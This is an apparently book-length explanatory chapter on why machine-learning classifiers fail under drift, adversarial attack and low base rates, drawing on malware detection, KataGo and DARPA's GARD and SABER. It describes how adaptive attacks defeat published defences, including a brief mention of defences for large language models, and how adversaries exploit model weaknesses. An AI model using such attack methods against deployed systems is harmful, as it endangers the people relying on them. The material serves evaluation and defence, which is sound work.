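Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences of the previous decade for ten kinds of mistake. One kind, data snooping, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. It includes ignoring the order of events (temporal snooping), using the test set too early, and cleaning data with information that nobody would have in practice. The researchers did not report temporal snooping separately, so its share may be lower.

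Every paper had at least three of the ten problems. The reviewers had all published in the same field. In a survey, 49 researchers whose papers were reviewed agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

Arp and colleagues also showed how much the source of the data can affect a detector's results. Drebin caught 96% of malware when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. In that test, the web address of Google Play was one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app. When both kinds of app came from Google Play, Drebin caught 85% of malware. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless and the detector still labelled those correctly.

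### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *LAMDA*, the longest test so far, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained several standard models to detect malware, using apps from 2013 and 2014. The best model's F1 score fell from 97% on held-out months of those years to 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 47% on apps from 2018 to 2025. About 37% of the apps are malware, which is unrealistically high and inflates F1 but doesn't affect the share of malware missed. That share rose from about 2% to 51% and then 64%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Harmless apps seem to have changed less than malicious ones in ways that matter for detection.

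Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024, so a model's age alone does not determine how bad it has become. Drift can also be much slower. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the score of a detector using a standard feature set for Windows programs fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and late 2024.

An average can even improve while performance on part of the task gets much worse. In *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026), a model's score for separating network attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908 over three successive periods. But its score for recognising reconnaissance, in which an intruder explores a network, fell from 0.458 to 0.093.

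Some newer systems use large language models to judge what an app does, without training on old labelled apps. *Moirae* (2026) kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while CL-Malware, a detector trained on older apps, fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) had an F1 score above 84% in all five years. These are large improvements, and reasoning about an app's behaviour may well stay accurate for longer than matching its features. But the tests used apps that were already years old, and the language models had probably trained on text about the same malware. If so, the models had information that was not available when the apps appeared, which a time-ordered test is meant to prevent. Testing on apps that appeared after the language model was trained would settle whether this affected the results.

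### Alarms, rejection and retraining

A drift alarm compares incoming cases with the training data. In the version that Haque and colleagues used, a neural network converts each app into a point, placing apps from the same family close together. The program measures the distance from a new app to the centre of the nearest family and raises an alarm if that distance is far outside the family's normal spread. This method needs no labels for new apps, but it does not supply them. It also misses pure concept shift, such as the requisitioned grain lorries. An alarm that tracks the error rate would detect this shift, but only after someone has labelled the cases.

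Rejection handles cases one at a time. A method called Transcend measures how much a new app differs from known members of its assigned class, and compares the result with how much those members differ from one another. If the app is too unusual, the program withholds its verdict and a person examines the app. Rejection therefore depends on the model's measure of what is unusual, and drift can make that measure less reliable too. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found that elaborate methods did not necessarily rank doubtful apps better than a neural network's ordinary confidence score did.

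Retraining adds recent labelled cases to the training set and fits the model again. Labelling everything is expensive, so active learning asks people to label only the cases the model is least sure about. Pendlebury and colleagues compared these remedies over the 24 months of their test:

| Remedy | Apps to label | Apps set aside (Drebin / MaMaDroid) | Average F1, Drebin | Average F1, MaMaDroid |
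|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Monthly retraining, 1% labelled | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Monthly retraining, 10% labelled | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Monthly retraining, all labelled | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Rejection helped Drebin and made MaMaDroid slightly worse. Active learning was the better option, since labelling a tenth of the apps brought nearly all the benefit of labelling every one. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps takes nine days of work over two years, and labelling all of them takes 900. Even the best result stayed well below Drebin's 0.91 on mixed data.

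### Late labels

The retraining figures in the table are optimistic because the experiment supplied each month's labels immediately. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from antivirus programs, whose verdicts settle after about a year, and ended their data set in 2016 to make sure the verdicts had settled. A company retraining in 2015 would not have had those settled labels. *SEED* (2026) deals with this delay by waiting one, three or eleven months before training on new apps. Alam and colleagues attribute the delays to long queues for automated analysis and a shortage of human analysts.

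If drift is steady, the accuracy lost to late labels is easy to calculate. Suppose the truck classifier loses two percentage points of accuracy for each month that passes after its newest labelled images were taken. Labels arrive three months late, and the makers retrain every month. On the day of retraining, the newest labelled images are three months old, so the model is six points less accurate than one trained on current labels. Just before the next retraining, those images are four months old and the gap is eight points. If a model with current labels would be right 97% of the time, the deployed model's accuracy falls from 91% to 89% over each month and returns to 91% at each retraining.

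In general, if accuracy falls by r points a month, labels arrive d months late and retraining happens every m months, the shortfall varies between r · d and r · (d + m). Retraining every week instead of every month would narrow the range to between 6 and about 6.5 points. Halving the label delay instead would lower it to between 3 and 5 points. The overnight retraining by Maven's suppliers therefore addressed only part of the problem. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, which deals with financial systems, adds another delay, the time between retraining a model and putting it into service. If that took two weeks, the truck classifier's shortfall would grow by another point.

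The calculation is different for other kinds of drift. If a new type of truck appears overnight, the model has no labelled example of it for three months, and the next retraining may be up to a month after that. With seasonal drift, labels for data from the first snow arrive three months later, when the snow is melting.

Makers can try to do without new labels by training the model on its own confident answers, a method called pseudo-labelling. This can work when change is gradual, because the model is still mostly right about the next small step. But if it is confidently wrong, it learns its own mistakes and makes more of them. Alam and colleagues describe how this happened to DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector whose performance collapsed when other researchers tested it on data with a realistic share of malware. The method Alam and colleagues propose reduces the risk by setting separate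 confidence thresholds for malicious and harmless apps, but it still has no independent check on its answers.

The army may never learn the correct label for an object that a weapon has classified. Someone has to establish what the object was, perhaps by reaching the wreck or finding better imagery, and a strike can destroy the evidence. Cases in which the system did not fire may get even less attention, so the army would learn little about the military trucks the system had missed.

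### What theory guarantees

Online learning is the branch of theory that deals with learners who must keep acting while they learn. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, published in a journal in 2015, consider a learner who chooses a setting X_t in each of T rounds and pays a cost f_t(X_t). The cost function f_t may change from round to round. After each choice, the learner gets noisy information about the cost, such as a rough indication of which way to adjust the setting. Regret is the total expected cost minus the cost of making the best choice in every round:

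regret = E[Σ f_t(X_t)] − Σ f_t(x_t*)

Here x_t* is the best setting in round t, which only someone who knew the cost functions in advance could always choose. The total amount of change has a limit, the variation budget V_T. To measure it, take the largest difference that each change makes to the cost of any setting, and add these up:

Σ max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)| ≤ V_T

For convex costs, which have no misleading local minimum, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to

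V_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Dividing by T gives an average regret per round of (V_T / T)^(1/3), times a constant. With 1,000 rounds, (V_T / T)^(1/3) is 0.1 for a budget of 1 and 0.2 for a budget of 8. If the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does almost as well as someone who knew every change in advance. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, no method can achieve this.

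One method that reaches the best rate runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a fixed number of rounds, discards what it has learned, and starts again. Longer runs give the algorithm more data, but more of that data is out of date. The best length is about (T / V_T)^(2/3) rounds, where T is the total number of rounds and V_T is the budget. With T = 1,000, that is 100 rounds for a budget of 1 and 25 for a budget of 8. The designer therefore has to know the budget in advance. If the true budget is far above the estimate, the method may lose its guarantee altogether.

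Later work relaxed this requirement. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) tested an algorithm that doesn't need to know the budget, in a related setting. But the regret still depends on how much change occurs, so a commander who wants a guaranteed level of performance before the fighting starts needs a limit on V_T. The theorem also assumes prompt feedback and convex costs, and neural networks do not have convex costs.

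A factory owner can limit change by fixing the camera, the lighting and the range of products, but nobody has that control over a war. The budget would have to cover vehicles that allies have not yet delivered, future movements of the front, and the decisions of an enemy who benefits from causing more change. Records of earlier fighting show how much changed then, but using them to set the limit assumes that the pace of change will stay the same, which raises Hume's problem again.

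Conditions may still change more slowly for autonomous weapons than for malware detectors. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argues that cyber defence is harder for machine learning than autonomous weapons are, because attackers can probe a network constantly, while engagements between weapons are episodic and military capabilities evolve more slowly. This is plausible for the trucks themselves, which take far longer to replace than code, but less so for paint, netting and the use of civilian lorries. Hoffman was also writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Episodic fighting also produces fewer cases to learn from. An army can give each model an expiry date and test it on recent labelled cases before renewing it, but it has to guess how fast conditions will change when it sets the date.

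## When an opponent adapts to the model

Adversarial adaptation is a change of behaviour that an opponent makes to defeat a model. An opponent who knows about the model looks for conditions in which it fails and then creates them. Drift caused by snow, by contrast, happens whether or not the model can recognise trucks in snow. Some of the drift in Android malware was probably adaptation, since people who write malicious apps want to escape detection.

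### Average and worst case

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model will do against such an opponent. For example, two truck classifiers, A and B, might each get 97% of randomly chosen test images of trucks right. A mislabels 3% of trucks, whatever the angle, light or netting, and always recognises the rest. B mislabels each truck in 3% of its possible appearances and recognises it in the others. If the enemy can choose how every truck looks, A's accuracy stays at 97% but B's falls to zero.

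A real opponent can't try every appearance. Suppose B's errors occur at random, and the opponent can test 20 appearances for each truck and keep any that causes an error. It will find one for 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, of its trucks. With 100 attempts per truck, the figure is 95%. The damage therefore depends on how many attempts the opponent gets and whether it learns the results, and a test score measures neither.

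### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers on pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset after changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard gets 94.78% of the original pictures right and 0.00% of the altered ones. The test searches for harmful changes with full access to the network, so it represents an opponent who can make a great many attempts.

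Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss:

min_θ E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here f_θ(x) is the model's output for image x, y is the correct label, L is the loss and E is the average over the distribution. Robust training uses a different objective, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give in describing a method by Madry and colleagues:

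min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is an alteration, and S is the set of alterations the opponent can make. The inner maximum represents the opponent, who picks the most damaging alteration for each image. The outer minimum represents the designer, who picks the parameters knowing the opponent will do this. The formula still averages over trucks, but it uses the worst appearance of each truck instead of a typical one. By this standard, classifier A is far better than classifier B.

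The designer has to specify S in advance, much as the restarting method for drift needed a limit on the total change. This is easy for CIFAR-10, where S contains every change of up to 8 in each colour value. Nobody can specify as precisely what a crew could do to a truck with netting and mud. A model that resists every change in S may therefore still fail when someone covers the truck's bonnet with a tarpaulin.

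### A game in which the defender moves first

In the min-max objective, the designer fixes the model first, and the opponent then responds to it. Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game between a filter and spammers in 2004. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general version with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier, and Contestant, who knows it, can change his features at some penalty before he is classified. Jury wants to label Contestant correctly according to his original features.

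*Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) calls this a Stackelberg interaction, a game in which one side commits to a move and the other then responds. Its example is a university that publishes an admissions rule before students apply. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) explains that the university should choose the rule with the lowest error after applicants have responded to it. That may not be the rule that would have sorted last year's applicants most accurately.

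Finding that rule can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, designing even a roughly optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. The designer also must know what each change costs the other side. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* describes a learner that doesn't know these costs, so it announces a series of classifiers and learns from the reactions. An army could learn its enemy's costs in the same way, but the early rounds would include real failures.

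The effect of moving first is easy to calculate in a small example. A detector can look for either the heat of an engine or the outline of a vehicle, and the opponent can mask only one of these cues. The detector finds 90% of targets if the cue it uses is visible and 20% if the opponent has masked it.

| | Opponent masks heat | Opponent masks outline |
|---|---|---|
| Detector uses heat | 20% | 90% |
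| Detector uses outline | 90% | 20% |

In historical data, collected before opponents masked anything, the detector finds 90% of targets using either heat or outline. But if it always uses heat and the opponent knows this, the opponent masks the heat and the detector finds 20% of targets. The same happens if it always uses the outline.

The designer can do better by making the choice random. Let p be the probability that the detector uses heat. If the opponent masks heat, the detection rate is 0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p. If the opponent masks the outline, it is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. An opponent who knows p will choose the mask that gives the lower rate. With p at 0.7, the opponent masks heat and the detection rate is 41%. With p at 0.5, both rates are 55%, which is the most the designer can guarantee. The opponent can hold the rate to 55% by choosing each mask with equal probability.

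Every value of p scores 90% on the historical data, so training on that data gives no reason to build the random version. If heat had done even slightly better in the past, training would favour using heat every time.

Randomising works only if the opponent has to commit to a mask before it can tell which cue the detector will use. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) distinguishes people who know only the probabilities from people who respond to the classifier actually drawn. If the opponent could see the draw, the detector would again find only 20%. A designer who drew one cue at the factory for every unit would lose the benefit as soon as the opponent captured one. If each unit makes a fresh draw for each target, a captured unit reveals only the probabilities. The advantage goes to whichever side chooses last, knowing the other's choice, so a detector that could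 identify the masked cue before choosing which to use would find 90%.

A designer might prefer to use both cues. If the cues work independently and the detector reports a target when either one responds, masking one cue leaves a detection rate of 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 92%. The opponent then has to mask both, which takes more effort but cuts the rate to 36%. The detector also raises more false alarms, because either cue can now cause one.

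### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until researchers tried adaptive attacks on them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Each had been presented as able to withstand an opponent with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them obscured the gradient, which indicates which small changes to an image would increase the network's error. This made harmful changes harder to find but did not remove them, and Athalye and colleagues still found them. Under attack and used on their own, six of the seven had accuracies between 0% and 9%, and the seventh had 55%. The two defences that didn't obscure the gradient were Madry and colleagues' robust training, which kept 47% accuracy, and a variant of it, which kept 15%.

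Designers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then selected 13 published defences based on a variety of ideas and got past all of them, although almost all had passed their designers' adaptive tests. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own, and most of the defences gave no more protection than having no defence.

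The 13 defences were not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate. But it is strong evidence against relying on a designer's own test, since an attack may fail only because the person who made it missed an approach that would have worked. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. An army that buys target recognition software should therefore give little weight to a supplier's claim that its own attacks failed, and should pay someone else to try to break the software.

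*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also get past defences meant to stop people from manipulating large language models.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training puts the min-max objective into practice. At each step, the algorithm searches for a damaging alteration of every training image in the batch, and then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered images correctly. Of the approaches that Athalye and colleagues tested, this one held up best against full-knowledge attackers, and later researchers have improved it a good deal. RobustBench gives these scores:

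| Data set | Training | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (best in late 2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (best in 2026) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | Adversarial (best listed) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

These scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. A rival to the best CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but an adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top ImageNet model has 78.80% ordinary accuracy and 62.12% under attacks that change each colour value by at most 4. That model uses the same technique as the CIFAR-10 rival, so its score under attack may also be a little high. *Adversarial robustness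 does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured 79.1% ordinary accuracy and 53.1% under attack for another ImageNet model on the leaderboard.

Progress has taken a lot of computation and data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the best CIFAR-10 model, using 300 million synthetic images for a task with ten classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they calculate that the search for alterations makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. From the results of many smaller models, they predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however large the models become. Reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then used for AI.

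People also identify only about 90% of these images correctly. In a small trial, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some alterations changed the picture so much that people no longer saw the original object. A perfect score is therefore the wrong goal, and the best model is about 16 points below human performance, compared with 26 points below a perfect score.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points. The loss of accuracy seems to be shrinking. Robust ImageNet models from 2019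 averaged 62.6% on unaltered images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on how often the opponent interferes. Suppose it lowers the truck classifier's accuracy on unaltered trucks from 97% to 89% and raises its accuracy on altered trucks from 0% to 70%. If a is the share of trucks the enemy alters, the two versions do equally well when 8(1 − a) = 70a, so a is about 10%. Above that share, the adversarially trained version makes fewer mistakes. These figures assume that the enemy's alterations belong to the set S used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of alteration gives only limited protection against others.

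### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration in S can change the model's label for a given image, so even a cleverer search of S will not find one that does. The proof does not cover alterations outside S.

One common method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them all and takes the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. With two classes, no alteration smaller than R can change the result, where

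R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, R is about 0.58.

The formula also explains why certification reduces ordinary accuracy. Doubling the noise to 0.5 would double R if p stayed the same, but more noise also makes the truck harder for the model to recognise. If p fell to 84%, R would be about 0.50, smaller than before, and the model would mislabel some trucks it used to recognise. A designer who wants a larger guarantee must accept more of these errors. Labelling thousands of noisy copies of each image also takes time and computing power, which are scarce on a small drone.

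A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable under small alterations, but not that it is correct. If the model labels a civilian truck "military", those alterations won't change the label. The guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside S. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacks that succeeded against certified defences too.

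### KataGo

Image classifiers might be unusually easy to defeat because an attacker can adjust thousands of values in an image. An opponent has far less freedom in the board game Go, where a player can only place a stone or pass. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is much better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so every training game included an opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The best of these won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The winning program loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into positions with ring-shaped groups of stones, which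 KataGo evaluates very inaccurately. Human experts learned to use this approach without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's record against strong players showed no sign of this weakness, because they hardly ever produced such positions. Self-play didn't expose it either, because a program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses.

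The history of the attack also shows that repairing one weakness can leave others. The researchers had first found a different weakness, which affected KataGo when it looked ahead very little or not at all. They blocked it with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and that attacker found the weakness involving ring-shaped groups.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more thorough repairs. KataGo's developer had added examples of the dangerous positions to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, it won 92% of games. Another attacker won 91% of games through a weakness unrelated to ring-shaped groups. The developer then added positions from these new attacks,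 but the strongest version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to yet another attacker, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tried their own repair, training a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions beat it in 81% of games, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. To test whether the architecture was at fault, the researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the new program had the same weakness.

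The repairs helped somewhat. Most new attackers were less effective when the defender searched more deeply, and Tseng and colleagues think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the programs had learned to counter particular examples without learning the general idea. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations of one strategy that a beginner can learn to handle.

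KataGo's opponents could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of a program that never changed, an advantage that an enemy may lack. An enemy who captured a weapon could copy its model, unless the designers had protected the software, and then practise against it in simulation. Frequent updates would make the copy less useful, but the attack's success against other Go programs suggests that an enemy could still use an old version to find weaknesses in a new one.

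### Physical attacks

Results from digital tests may not carry over to the battlefield. In the RobustBench test, the attacker edits the image that reaches the network, whereas an enemy can only change the truck or its surroundings. That change has to work at many distances and angles and in different light, even though the camera may blur it. The enemy also may not know which model it faces or whether an attempt succeeded. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) states that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. According to DARPA's programme page *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

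This is a good reason not to apply the 0% from CIFAR-10 to a drone's camera. But DARPA describes the risks as largely unknown, because the armed forces have had little ability to test for them. Some physical demonstrations do exist, including one cited by DARPA (2019) in which a model misclassified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although a person would still have recognised it as a stop sign.

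The laboratory tests also require the attacker's changes to be too small for a person looking at the image to notice, a restriction that doesn't exist in war. If a weapon selects its own targets, no person is looking, and the enemy can alter a truck as visibly as it likes. The Marines who approached DARPA's detector under a cardboard box had no access to its software. Digital tests therefore probably exaggerate the danger from subtle alterations and leave out most of the danger from crude ones.

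An attacker may also ignore the model and interfere with another part of the system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, said that the sensors, data links and surroundings offer more openings than the model alone.

The defender may not notice an attack. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a 2026 study for the British foreign ministry, warns that an attack can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. An army that blames bad weather for the effects of an attack will collect more images of bad weather instead of addressing the attack. The study also finds that a state could wrongly blame an adversary for a fault in its own system.

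### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reports that DARPA described the field at the time as increasingly pessimistic about finding defences. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aims to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that work against broad categories of attack rather than particular ones.

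GARD also set out to improve testing. DARPA (2021) released a virtual test platform, a library of attacks and defences, and a set of images for studying physical attacks on object detectors. It also released a collection of defences already known to be broken, so that others could practise finding the faults. DARPA noted that designers often expected a defence to work against many attacks, then discovered that a minor variation defeated it. This fits what Tramèr and colleagues found.

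In The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries Who Try to ‘Trick’*, DARPA official Matt Turek says that GARD produced state-of-the-art defences against both digital and physical attacks, but he gives no error rates. The article also reports that some of the tools went to the Pentagon's AI office. In published tests, a model with a state-of-the-art defence still mislabels about a quarter of altered CIFAR-10 images.

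The Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, which began seeking proposals in 2025, aims to measure the risk to whole systems. Its red team, a group that plays the enemy, may combine physical changes with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the model itself. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to "discriminative AI", such as models that classify what a sensor detects, and excludes large language models.

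Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises. In one, a self-driving ground vehicle crosses terrain while the red team tries to slow it down. In the other, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions while the red team tries to make them fail. For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its speed without interference. If the speed falls from 20 to 12 kilometres per hour, P is 0.6. The red team's score is

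R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A quick, cheap attack that greatly slows the vehicle gets a high score. DARPA wants the red team to score 40% above its starting level by the last experiment of each exercise.

Speed or mission success is a more useful measure to a commander than classification accuracy. An attack that causes many labelling errors may hardly matter if the vehicle has other sensors, while one error at the wrong moment could end a mission. Using this score encourages better attacks but does not by itself produce a better defence. Red-team attacks can also establish only a minimum level of vulnerability, since a real enemy may have more time and different ideas.

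DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced another contract, worth $4 million, in May. That contract includes field tests and runs for two years, so the full results may not arrive before 2028.

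## When rare events matter most

A classifier can be wrong about most of the targets it reports if real targets are rare among the things it examines, even when conditions match its training data and no enemy interferes. Rarity also leaves the model with few examples of the cases that matter most, and makes a low failure rate very hard to prove.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are what the system is looking for. Suppose a drone's software examines 100,000 vehicles, and one in 1,000 is a missile launcher. The software raises an alarm for 99% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles. It therefore detects 99 of the 100 launchers, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

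Bayes' rule gives this result for any set of rates. Let T mean that a vehicle is a target and A that the software raises an alarm. The probability that both are true is P(A) · P(T | A), and it is also P(T) · P(A | T). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives

P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T) / P(A)

Every alarm comes either from a target or from something else, so

P(A) = P(T) · P(A | T) + P(not T) · P(A | not T)

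For the launchers, P(T | A) is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 9.0%. If the detector stays the same and only the base rate changes, the share of correct alarms varies enormously:

| Share of vehicles that are targets | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

An army therefore cannot tell from a supplier's figures of "99% detection and 1% false alarms" how often an alarm will be correct, because that also depends on where the army uses the detector.

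A 9% success rate may be good enough for software that only marks candidates on a screen. An analyst then looks at 1,098 vehicles instead of 100,000, and all but one of the launchers are among them. But a weapon that attacks whenever the same software raises an alarm attacks about ten other vehicles for every launcher.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the software require stronger evidence, but it then misses more targets. If a stricter setting detects 70% of launchers and flags one in 10,000 other vehicles, 87.5% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 30 of the 100 launchers.

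A second sensor can help more if it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. A system that reports only vehicles flagged by both sensors still finds 98% of launchers, and about 91% of its alarms are right. Independence is hard to achieve, though. A lorry carrying a long pipe, for example, may look like a launcher to both sensors, and the second alarm then adds little evidence.

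### Intrusion detection

The same arithmetic limits software that looks for intruders in computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each affects ten records, 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are right.

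Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector more than missed intrusions do. At a low false-alarm rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of alarms that are correct from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Some came close to the requirement, including the best detectors of known attack patterns, but Axelsson doubted that they would do as well on real networks. The most ambitious tests, run for DARPA, used simulated traffic. When the testers introduced new kinds of attack, detection fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that false alarms did not rise because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless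 traffic.

People's reactions to false alarms make the problem worse. Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion detection staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cites old security advice that a burglar should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An enemy could similarly exploit a target detector by setting it off with harmless objects until the crew stops looking.

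The site in Axelsson's example is imaginary, and he noted that the base rates were his own estimates. He also said that proving that detectors could not meet the standard would take as much further work as proving that they could. Erbacher and colleagues returned to his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) and called for researchers to analyse false alarms as closely as correct detections.

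### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, reported an American launch and then four more. According to RFE/RL, the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought the United States would open a war with a barrage, since five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

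Bayes' rule shows why this was sound reasoning. Nobody knew the base rate of American attacks, but suppose the chance on any given night was one in 10,000, and that Oko gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if Oko was certain to detect a real attack, an alarm would be right only about 9% of the time. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with five missiles, while false alarms usually looked like a small attack, the probability that this alarm was real drops to about 0.5%. Multiplying the base rate by ten raises that probability only to about 5%. A higher base rate is plausible because the danger of war was unusually high that month, after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September and killed 269 people.

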